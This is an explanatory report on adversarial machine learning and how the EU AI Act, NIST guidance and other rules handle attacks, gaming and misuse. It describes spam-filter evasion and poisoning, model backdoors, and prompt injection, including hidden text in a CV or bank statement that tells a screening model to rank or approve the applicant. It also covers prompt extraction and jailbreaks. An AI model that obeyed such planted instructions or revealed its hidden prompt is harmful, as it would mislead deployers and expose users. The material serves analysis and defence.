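# How AI Regulation Deals with Gaming, Adversarial Manipulation and Misuse of Machine-Learning Systems

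## What manipulation of a learning system is

A machine-learning system works out from many examples which features tend to go with which answer, then applies the result to new cases, rather than following rules that a programmer wrote. Companies and public bodies use such systems to sort email, screen job applicants, score borrowers, check identities and answer questions. In each of these uses, some people want a different answer from the one the system is about to give, and they can often get it because much of the data comes from outside. The research field that studies this deliberate interference is called adversarial machine learning. Lawmakers took up the subject later. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires certain systems to resist manipulation, and other countries and industry regulators have their own rules. Developers now have to consider both what the law requires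 and what research shows is achievable.

### A spam filter and the people who write to it

The spam filter is among the oldest cases and still the easiest to follow. Many filters use a method called naive Bayes. From a stock of messages that users have marked as spam or legitimate, the software counts how often each word turns up in either pile and gives the word a weight: the logarithm of its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. A new message then gets a score,

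score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

and the filter blocks the message if the score lies above a threshold. "Viagra" has a positive weight, the vocabulary of ordinary office mail a negative one. Because the weights simply add up, a sender need not remove the sales pitch. Enough words with negative weights will cancel it.

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how many words a spammer must add to a blocked message to get it through. They tested two filters trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. They rescaled the weights so that the typical blocked message scored 1 above the threshold, which means that adding a word with a weight of −0.01 moved that message one per cent of the way to the threshold. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because spammers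 already padded their mail with such words and the filters had learned to associate them with spam. Common English words worked, but it usually took more than a thousand of them. Words that are frequent in news reports or online discussions but rare in spam worked far better. With the best list for each filter, adding fewer than 150 words got half of the blocked spam through.

A sender who could send test messages to the filter and see which ones it blocked needed to add only 30 words. The sender first builds two messages that differ by a single word and fall on opposite sides of the filter's threshold. The sender then adds candidate words, one at a time, to the message that is just barely blocked, and keeps any word that gets it through. Sometimes fewer than 30 words are enough. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reviews an experiment in which adding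 one word significantly reduced the accuracy of conventional filters.

A spam filter can be manipulated even if it has no fault. Standard learning methods assume that whatever produces the data does not react to the classifier. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that this assumption is false for spam, fraud and intrusion detection, where adversaries change the data in response to the classifier. They modelled spam filtering as a game in which the sender looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message classified as legitimate, and makes them only if they cost less than getting through is worth. A spammer, for example, will not change an advertisement so much that it no longer sells anything. In this model, a good filter makes evasion cost most senders more than it is worth.

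A sender can also attack the learning process itself. Organisations retrain their filters on recent mail to keep them up to date, and some of that mail comes from the attacker. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried this in 2008 on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They added messages to its training mail that each contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. Users would correctly mark such messages as spam, and the filter, once trained on them, treated ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail. With 101 of these messages in a training set of 10,000, most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter on. That one per cent share understates how much text the attacker had to send, because the messages were so long. At two per cent of the messages, they held about seven times as many words as the whole original dataset.

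A narrower version aims at a single email. A contractor who wants a spam filter to block a rival's bid can send spam containing the rival's name, products and staff. When Nelson and colleagues let the attacker guess 30 per cent of the words in the target message, the filter's classification changed for 60 per cent of the targets. In all these experiments, the attacker only had to send email, which a mail system is meant to receive, and did not have to break into anything.

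### Where manipulation gets in

As spam filters show, attackers can manipulate a model through the data it learns from or the inputs it receives in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, describes other routes and sorts them partly by the stage in a system's life at which the attacker acts.

**Training data.** Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later misbehaves. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and the company took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier. Both systems were open to attack because they kept updating themselves after release. Models trained on the open web are vulnerable in a different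 way. A training set may consist of a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the domains on the list and change their content.

Many developers take a pre-trained model, one that someone else has trained, and adapt it to their own purpose. The supplier may have tampered with the model, which is called model poisoning. A common form is the backdoor, in which the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and relabels those images as one chosen class. The finished model gives the chosen answer whenever the patch appears but otherwise behaves normally, so a buyer who tests it on ordinary pictures finds nothing wrong. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived fine-tuning, the further training a buyer does with its own data, and other work in which they survived extra safety training.

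**Inputs at the time of use.** An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model gets it wrong, and using one is called evasion. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. Prompt injection exploits a weakness specific to language models, which receive their instructions and the material they are to work on as one stream of text, so a sentence in the material can act as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the sentence is in a document or web page that the model reads. If an assistant summarises a page containing a hidden instruction to pass on the user's data, the user is the victim and may never see the instruction.

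Real attackers often use simpler methods than those in the research literature. Researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had used none of the optimisation methods common in academic papers.

**Outputs.** Someone who can only query a model may still learn things its owner wanted to keep secret, such as whether a certain patient's record was in the training data (which is itself revealing if the data came from a study of a rare disease), how the model behaves in enough detail to copy it, or what hidden instructions it runs on. Attempts to extract such information are called confidentiality attacks. With some language models, a small set of fixed requests, including one to repeat every sentence in the conversation, recovered more than 60 per cent of the hidden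 prompts. Leaked information also helps with the other attacks. The spammer who needs 30 words where others need 150 gained that advantage by reading the filter's verdicts, and an attacker with a copy of a model can use it to practise attacks.

### Attack, gaming and misuse

The word "manipulation" covers kinds of conduct that the law has reason to treat very differently. People who put stickers on a road sign or plant pages in a training set attack the system from outside and have no legitimate dealings with it. A loan applicant does have legitimate dealings with the lender, who is entitled to judge her, and she is entitled to make her case. If she pays down a credit card the week before she applies because she has heard that this will raise her score, she is gaming the system, which means changing her behaviour or data to get a better result without breaking in. Gaming can be deceitful,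 but it can also be the behaviour the lender hoped to encourage.

Misuse is the use of a system that is working properly for a purpose its provider did not intend. For example, a person might use a language model's ability to write fluent letters to produce a fraudulent one.

The mathematics does not distinguish between these categories. Dalvi and colleagues list website owners who manipulate pages and links to climb the search rankings alongside fraudsters and terrorists. This grouping suited their purpose, since all of these people change an input when they gain more from the change than they lose by making it. The cases differ in the person's relationship to the system and in whether the system has made an error. A developer can try to keep outsiders away from its training data, but a lender cannot keep out its own applicants. Tests of accuracy under attack will not catch misuse, because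 a system that writes a fraudulent letter competently has made no error.

Some conduct is hard to classify. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, so it is an attack on the safeguards for the purpose of misuse. Vassilev and colleagues put it in a separate category, "misuse enablement". If the model had no safeguards, the same request would be misuse alone. In the second half of 2020, the American face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people in order to claim unemployment benefit. These attempts are better described as attacks because the claimants posed as somebody else, although they resemble gaming in that the claimants were the people the system was meant to judge.

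Official guidance tends to blur these distinctions. PANELFIT's *Resilience to attack and security*, part of a set of European guidelines on data protection in AI, covers altered road signs, information leaking out of trained models and the use of a finished system for quite different purposes under one heading. The AI Act's cybersecurity duty is narrower. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) notes that the duty concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties". That phrase fits someone who puts a sticker on a road sign much better than it fits a loan applicant.

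### How to measure resistance

Any claim that a system withstands manipulation needs a limit on what the attacker may do, since an attacker who may replace a picture of a stop sign with a picture of a cat will always succeed. For images, the usual limit is a maximum distance between the original x and the altered version x′, written ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the attacker's budget. The distance can be the number of pixels changed (ℓ0), the overall size of the change (ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes) or the largest change to any single pixel (ℓ∞). With an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than 8 steps. For spam, the natural budget is the number of added words.

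Such limits approximate a requirement that is harder to write down, which is that the altered input must still do its job. People must still see a stop sign, and the advertisement must still sell. The approximation is often poor for text, because two prompts can mean the same thing but look completely different. For example, Vassilev and colleagues mention chatbots that refused a forbidden word in plain English but complied when the user drew the same word out of keyboard characters.

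A classifier that correctly labels 950 of 1,000 unaltered test images has a clean accuracy of 95 per cent. If an attacker can then alter each image within the budget and the classifier still labels 620 correctly, its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it gets right under that particular attack, is 62 per cent. By convention, the 620 are all among the original 950, because the attacker can leave an image alone if the classifier already gets it wrong.

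The attack success rate depends on what one counts. The attack turned 330 of 950 right answers into wrong ones, or about 35 per cent. Counting every wrong answer under attack, including the 50 that needed no attacker, gives 38 per cent. The difference is larger between counting attempts and counting cases. Suppose a single attempt works one time in a hundred and attempts are independent. An attacker who may try 100 times on the same case then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Both "1 per cent" and "63 per cent" describe that system accurately, but a reader who sees only one of them will misjudge it.

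Nolte and colleagues describe another common measure of robustness, the difference between accuracy on unaltered and altered data. A smaller difference means more robustness. In the example, the difference is 33 percentage points. This measure is misleading on its own. A classifier that scores 60 per cent on clean images and 58 per cent under attack has a gap of only two points, but it is less accurate than the example classifier in both conditions.

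Robust accuracy also holds only for the attack used to measure it. A cleverer attack, or the same attack with a larger budget, can lower it, so the figure is an upper limit on how well the system will do against a determined opponent. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) therefore recommends plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack, since the classifier that does better on clean data may do worse under a stronger attack. Lowd and Meek's spam result is stated as such results should be, with a success rate (half of the blocked spam), a budget (30 words) and the attacker's access (test messages to the filter).

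### From spam research to EU policy

Biggio and Roli trace the study of attacks on machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi's group, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes to an email could get it past a filter and leave it readable. Many computer scientists date the field to the discovery that deep neural networks are easy to fool, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. In 2005 spammers began to put their text into attached images. When filters began extracting that text, spammers covered the images with random noise that defeated the extraction. Meanwhile, researchers had begun to sort attacks into those on training and those on the finished model. The first poisoning attack, on software that generates signatures for computer worms, appeared in 2006.

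In 2013, Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently found a general method for computing the changes. An attacker who knows the inside of a model can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would move the output, and use it to find changes that produce a wrong answer. Szegedy's group applied this to deep networks for image recognition and produced pictures that look unchanged to a person but that the network misclassifies. The group called these pictures adversarial examples. The finding mattered more than the spam work because deep networks were by then the leading method in computer vision, and nobody could blame the weakness on a method as crude as adding up word weights.

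In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission issued its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. One of the requirements was "technical robustness and safety", which, according to PANELFIT, had four parts: resilience to attack and security; a fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; and reliability and reproducibility. The Commission's 2020 White Paper also treated resistance to attack as part of robustness. Nolte and colleagues found that the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act was the first official document to separate the two, placing resistance to attack under cybersecurity and leaving unintended errors and faults under robustness.

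The final Act preserves the division, except that a recital (part of the explanatory preamble) still includes resilience against attempts to alter a system's use under technical robustness. Researchers never adopted the change. When they publish a figure for "adversarial robustness" or "robust accuracy", they are mostly reporting on what the Act calls cybersecurity, so an engineer who looks for the duty to resist adversarial examples under the Act's robustness heading will not find it there.

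## Which duties EU law places on providers

The AI Act's rules depend mostly on how AI is used, not on the technique behind it. *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity* (Jugel, 2025), a slide presentation from the Commission's AI Office, divides AI systems into four groups. Some uses, such as social scoring, are illegal. Others, such as recruitment and medical devices, are high-risk and must meet many requirements. Chatbots and similar systems have only disclosure duties. The Act sets no rules for the remaining systems, which include video games and the spam filters that were the first subject of research on manipulation. General-purpose models, which developers build into many different products, have their own chapter. A provider therefore has to classify its product before it can know whether the law requires any resistance to attack.

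### Which systems are high-risk

A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. An employer that builds a screening tool for its own vacancies is therefore a provider. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the Act's current scope. Providers anywhere in the world fall under the Act if they sell in the EU or if people in the EU use their systems' output. Systems that exist only for scientific research are exempt, and so is testing before release, unless it takes place in real-world conditions.

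Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a product covered by EU product law, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. In the second, the system serves a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services such as credit.

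A provider on the use route can argue that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider must then document that conclusion and register the system. This exemption is not available for systems that profile people, which include most CV screeners and credit scorers. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things like a person's performance at work or financial situation.

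### Errors and attacks under Article 15

Under *Article 15*, reproduced on the European Commission's website, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4, which deals with accidents, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. The provider must take both technical and organisational measures, such as a backup system.

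Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must include, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". Prompt injection is not named in the list, but it fits fairly well under adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make the model err. Nolte and colleagues also read the list as open-ended. The provider's measures must cover prevention, detection, response and repair, so hardening a model before release will seldom be enough.

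Nolte and colleagues match paragraph 4 to research on non-adversarial robustness, a model's ability to keep working when its data change for reasons other than an attack. Paragraph 4 would apply if a hospital bought a new X-ray machine and a model trained on images from the old one made more mistakes. Adversarial robustness belongs under paragraph 5, which would apply if someone altered the pixels of a scan so that the model missed a tumour.

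The match is only a rule of thumb, as the paper acknowledges. Paragraph 5 also covers ordinary security problems, such as the theft of a model's weights or a flood of requests that brings a service down, and the paper places jailbreaks there too. The rule still prevents the serious mistake of relying on the same tests for both paragraphs. Testing a model on blurred and noisy images gives a provider evidence for paragraph 4 but almost none for paragraph 5, because random noise does not target the model's weak points as an attacker does.

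Paragraph 4 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to prevent biased outputs from feeding back into the systems' future inputs. For example, a lender's model may receive repayment data only for people it approved, so it never learns that some of those it rejected would have repaid. The duty does not cover models that are trained only once, but Nolte and colleagues point out that these can also suffer from feedback loops, because their decisions change the behaviour of the people they later judge. They conclude that the provider may still have to address such loops under the general duty of accuracy.

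### Where the wording causes trouble

The definition of cybersecurity in the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 covers anything that could harm networks, information systems or their users, whether by intent or by accident. The later AI Act splits this concept, treating deliberate harm under cybersecurity and accidents under robustness. Nolte and colleagues consider the split artificial. It also affects certification. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a system certified under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, so far as the certificate covers them. The certificate may also deal partly with accidents, but it is unclear whether that part helps the provider meet its robustness duty.

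"Model flaws" is even harder to interpret because, unlike the other items in paragraph 5, it is not an established term in machine learning. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a bug, a programmer's mistake. But poisoning and evasion work on models without such mistakes, as the spammers' good words worked on a filter that was adding up its weights correctly. If "model flaws" means bugs, the term adds a modest duty to check the code, but it has no obvious limit if it covers any property of a model that an attacker can use. Nolte and colleagues choose a reading close to the broader one, defining flaws as whatever enables someone to exploit an AI-specific vulnerability, and ask the standards bodies to settle the term's meaning.

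That reading depends on the term "AI-specific", which the Act also leaves undefined. One suggested test is to imagine replacing the system's model with hand-written rules. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific. For a CV screener, this test can separate two tricks that an employer would probably see as the same. If an applicant hides a list of keywords in white type on a white background, a hand-written rule that counts keywords would count them too, so the weakness is not AI-specific, and the provider's duty to deal with it rests only on the general wording of paragraph 5. If the hidden text instead instructs a language model to rank the applicant first, replacing the model would remove the weakness, so the specific list applies.

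Another difficulty is that the Act regulates systems, while researchers mostly study models. A system also contains an interface, databases, perhaps sensors, and filters that process the model's inputs and outputs. Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results, a step for which they see no agreed method. A model's robust accuracy of 62 per cent does not show how well the whole system will withstand attacks, because an upload filter may reject most of the altered images, or an unprotected database may let the attacker bypass the model. An average over the components would not help much either, since an attacker will look for the weakest one.

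Finally, paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, whereas paragraph 4 and other EU security laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation, also require organisational measures. These matter more for some attacks. For example, whether anyone can poison a training set depends largely on who may edit it and who checks the changes. Nolte and colleagues leave open whether cybersecurity implicitly includes organisational measures. They see a partial remedy in Article 26, which requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure they use the system according to its instructions. But this duty falls on deployers, and poisoning usually happens before they have the system.

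### Foreseeable misuse under Article 9

Article 15 concerns people who make a system go wrong. Misuse falls under a separate duty to manage risk, in Article 9. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text as amended to July 2026. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. It must also evaluate the risks that arise under "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and any it finds by monitoring the product after sale. It must then adopt measures to manage all these risks, and repeat the process for as long as the system is in use.

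Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that could be expected from human behaviour or interaction with other software, including other AI systems. The provider's instructions, documentation and advertising determine the intended purpose, so advertising a system for more uses broadens it. According to the explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 65* page, the provider should consider "readily predictable human behaviour" for the particular system. For example, it is easy to predict that a manager might use a tool for ranking job applicants to decide which employees to dismiss.

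Article 9 has a drafting gap. Paragraph 2(d) calls for measures against the risks identified under point (a), but point (a) covers only intended use, while misuse appears in point (b). Read on its own, paragraph 2 would allow a provider to evaluate the risks of misuse and then do nothing about them. However, paragraph 5 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce all the risks found under paragraph 2 as far as technically feasible. Recital 65 also expects providers to mitigate foreseeable misuse, so it is safer to read Article 9 as requiring measures against misuse as well.

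Article 9 limits the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Under Recital 65, providers should not have to give a system specific extra training to deal with foreseeable misuse, although they are encouraged to consider it. A provider could instead rely on access controls, output filters and clear instructions for use. The instructions must in any case describe the foreseeable circumstances that create risks.

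*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, introduced a much stricter rule on misuse. It bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers any other system if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, which under the explanatory recital includes foreseeable circumvention, in practice jailbreaks. If users get round the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures. The examples of suitable measures include refusal training, in contrast to the lenient approach in Recital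 65. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act does not require providers of most general-purpose models to make them resist manipulation. That duty applies only to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of registered users. The Commission states in its general questions and answers that the extra duties also apply to open-source models that pose systemic risk.

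Article 55(1)(a), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, requires providers to evaluate their models using state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing as part of that evaluation, in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page adds that this should happen in particular before the model first goes on the market, that the provider's own staff or independent outsiders may do the testing, and that the same rules apply whether the provider offers the model alone or inside a product. Article 55(1)(a) sets no minimum score, but the general duty to mitigate systemic risks requires a provider to deal with any serious weakness it finds.

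Article 55(1)(d) requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page lists what this protection should take into account: accidental leaks of the model, unauthorised releases, theft, cyberattacks and the "circumvention of safety measures". The last item brings jailbreaks under cybersecurity, but most of the suggested protections, such as securing weights and servers and controlling access to them, are designed to prevent theft and would do little against a cleverly worded prompt. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds some detail.

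Article 55 has no counterpart to the robustness duty in Article 15(4). Nolte and colleagues found nothing in it, or in the recitals, about resilience to noisy data or to data that have changed since training. They suggest that the omission may be political, because general-purpose models were absent from the Commission's first draft and entered the negotiations amid heavy media attention. They object that research has found these models vulnerable to such data too. A company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk system must make the whole system robust, which narrows the gap, but it may know little about how the model was trained and have no power to change it.

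### How much resistance is enough

The Act describes the required level of protection in four ways. Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to faults and "resilient" to attacks. General-purpose models with systemic risk need "adequate" cybersecurity protection.

Nolte and colleagues treat "appropriate" as the general principle and the other phrases in Article 15 as its applications. On this reading, the law is somewhat stricter about faults than about attacks. They consider the difference reasonable because a provider largely controls its own errors but cannot control what outsiders will try. However, their conclusion rests on two missing words, and "as resilient as possible" cannot be taken literally. Under Article 9(4), providers must balance the requirements,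 and some studies have found that making a model more robust lowers its accuracy on normal data, though others have found that a model can have both. A provider that maximised resilience could therefore fail the accuracy requirement.

They are less certain about "adequate" and "appropriate". In English, "adequate" suggests a minimum and "appropriate" suggests the right level for the situation, which may be higher. But the Act probably uses them to set the same standard. The French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use one word for both, which is unlikely if the legislator wanted two standards, and Recital 115 uses both English words in a single sentence about the same protections. A lower standard for general-purpose models would make some sense, because nobody can list all the settings in which people will use them, but the translations seem the better evidence.

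What these adjectives require in a given case depends mainly on two other provisions. One is Article 8(1), under which high-risk systems must comply in the light of their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". No known method makes a complex model immune to every attack, and attackers adapt to each new defence, so providers cannot be required to make their systems immune. But a defence that was experimental when a product was released may become normal practice two years later, so a provider can fall behind the state of the art without changing its product. Because risk management is a continuous duty, the provider has to notice such changes. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, similarly interprets the Act as requiring measures that reflect the state of the art, within limits set by precaution and proportionality.

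Article 9(5) requires that the risk remaining after the provider has taken its measures be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so the same attack success rate may be acceptable in one product but not in another. If one altered file in a hundred gets past a CV screener, an employer may interview someone it should have rejected, whereas the same rate for altered scans in a diagnostic system may leave a patient without treatment.

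The Act gives no figure for either product. It requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. Providers therefore set their own pass mark, at least until harmonised standards set one or explain how to choose it. The draft standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, could do this. Whoever sets the threshold should state whether it applies per attempt or per attacked case.

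### Whether customers and applicants count as attackers

Article 15(5) protects against "unauthorised third parties", while Recital 76, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to "malicious third parties". Many of the people who manipulate AI systems are authorised to use them, so they can fit the recital's wording without fitting the article's.

A woman logs in to her bank's website with her own password, applies for a loan, and uploads a bank statement containing hidden text that instructs the bank's language model to approve her. She is a third party because she is neither the provider nor the bank. If "unauthorised" describes a person's status, the duty does not cover her, because she has an account and the bank invited her to apply. The duty does cover her if the word describes what a person does, since nobody gave her permission to instruct the model.

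The second reading fits the rest of the paragraph better. Adversarial examples and many confidentiality attacks arrive as ordinary inputs from people who are allowed to use the system. If that permission made them authorised, the provider would have no duty to resist much of what the paragraph lists. "Malicious" in Recital 76 also describes conduct, although recitals only guide interpretation and are not binding. The main counterargument is that security specialists often use "unauthorised" to describe access, as Recital 115 does in the phrase "unauthorised access". A provider that relied on this argument would take a considerable risk.

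The answer changes if the applicant pays down her credit card the week before she applies. Her data are true and the score responds as its designers intended, so she has exploited no vulnerability, however one reads "unauthorised". An applicant who overstates her income falls between these two cases. She has no permission to lie, but the same lie would deceive a human clerk who did not ask for payslips. One can call the missing check a system vulnerability, but it is hardly specific to AI.

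Honest gaming also falls outside the Act's concept of misuse, because the bank is still using the system for its intended purpose. The provider still has the general duty to keep the system accurate throughout its lifecycle, perhaps together with paragraph 4, which mentions inconsistencies that arise from a system's "interaction with natural persons". If enough applicants learn to produce the signals of a good borrower without being one, the score becomes less accurate, and the provider has to respond as it would to any other loss of performance. The law would then treat the applicants' behaviour as a change in the environment rather than an attack.

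It is also unclear whether Article 15(5) covers insiders. A bank employee who tampers with the system to help a friend is unauthorised in any ordinary sense but is arguably not a third party. The provider would have to consider such tampering under Article 9, as foreseeable misuse. The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so no authority has had to enforce Article 15(5) or decide whom it covers.

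### What changed in 2026

The original timetable, which Jugel still showed in 2025, applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027. The European Union postponed both dates because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through product law. The amending regulation did not change the wording of Articles 9, 15 and 55.

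Systems already on the market get further relief. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly, at which point all the duties apply. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

This exemption works against the usual security advice to update often. A provider that sells an old model unchanged has no duty under Article 15 to make it resist attacks, but redesigning the model to withstand them may trigger every requirement at once. Much depends on what counts as a significant change, and the regulation does not settle whether retraining a classifier on new data each month is one.

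The amendment moved the EU's machinery regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, so most of the Act, including Articles 9 and 15, does not apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A maker of industrial robots with AI safety components will therefore find its duty to resist manipulation in machinery law, though the content should be much the same. For products that stay in Section A, such as medical devices, the Commission may limit particular AI Act requirements where the sector's own law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

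The amendment also added to the AI Act a link to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements. Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system that falls within that law and meets its conditions counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the legislators repeated it to make it more visible.

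Providers cannot use this presumption to avoid paragraph 5. It extends only as far as the provider's formal declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission's *Recital 77* page says the underlying risk assessment should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A provider that has encrypted its connections and patched its servers, but has never considered how a crafted input might affect its model, has not done the assessment that the presumption relies on. The presumption also does not affect the requirements for accuracy and robustness.

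### Sorting four products

The following table applies these rules to a frontier model released today and to three other products that are new to the market on the dates in the last column.

| Product | Category | Duties concerning manipulation and misuse | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener | High-risk by use (Annex III) | Articles 9 and 15 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI medical device | High-risk through product law (Annex I) | Articles 9 and 15, subject to any limits the Commission sets | 2 August 2028 |
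| Shop's chatbot | Transparency duties | None under Articles 9, 15 or 55 | Transparency duties since 2 August 2026 |
| Frontier model | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Article 55(1)(a) and (d) | 2 August 2025 |

The provider of a CV-screening tool that scores applicants cannot argue that its product performs only a minor task, because employment is one of the areas in Annex III and scoring applicants is profiling. The provider has to prepare for hidden instructions in CVs and for tampering with the past hiring data the model learns from. Under Article 9, it also has to consider what else a personnel department might do with the scores. If the provider first sells the tool in November 2027, none of these duties apply until it significantly changes the design.

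Under the AI Act, software that looks for tumours in X-ray images is high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. That body checks the Act's requirements in the same procedure. The provider needs evidence that the software works with a new scanner, for Article 15(4), and separate evidence that it withstands altered images, for Article 15(5). The provider should wait for the Commission's decisions in 2027 before assuming that Articles 9 to 15 will apply in full.

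If a customer talks the shop's chatbot into promising a 90 per cent discount, the provider has not broken any duty in Article 15. The provider must still meet the transparency rules, which include marking AI-generated text as such. Generators already on sale before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Different duties apply if the shop starts using the chatbot to decide which customers may pay in instalments, because assessing creditworthiness is a high-risk use. Whoever makes that change can become the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier must then give the new provider documentation and information about known failures, unless it had clearly ruled out such a conversion.

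The developer of a frontier model has had to carry out adversarial testing and protect the model against theft and circumvention since 2 August 2025, the start date for all the general-purpose duties according to the European Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These duties continue if another company builds the model into a CV screener. From December 2027, that company must also ensure that the finished product complies with Articles 9 and 15, including by addressing attacks that work only because of how the underlying model behaves. It will need information and technical access that only the developer can give, and the amended Article 25 requires the two companies to set these out in a written agreement.

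## What other countries and regulated industries require

The EU's AI Act sets a general duty to resist attacks but doesn't specify how resistant systems must be. Other jurisdictions mostly use different techniques. American and British agencies publish voluntary guidance. Some US states reward companies for testing their systems or require them to publish their safety plans. China sets pass rates for tests. The US medical device regulator assesses each product before it goes on sale.

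### Voluntary guidance in the United States and Britain

NIST, the US standards institute, has no power to give AI developers orders, and the taxonomy it publishes of attacks on machine-learning systems, by Vassilev and colleagues, is not binding. NIST published the current edition in March 2025 to give the writers of later standards and guides a common language. A developer can use it as a checklist, deciding for each attack whether an outsider could reach the data, inputs or outputs involved. But the taxonomy doesn't set a required level of resistance to attack, so developers cannot pass or fail it.

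NIST has not finished its guidance on what to do about these attacks. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. The draft adds considerations for AI to each outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* lists the draft's three focus areas as Secure, Detect and Thwart. Only Secure concerns attacks on AI systems. Detect covers defenders' use of AI, and Thwart covers attackers who use AI against ordinary networks.

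NIST planned to follow this with a fuller public draft in 2026. In November 2026 the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* ("super intelligence" has replaced "AI" on the page), still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST is also preparing "control overlays" for AI, which adapt its catalogue of security controls. Federal agencies already have to use that catalogue, so the overlays may have more practical effect than the profile.

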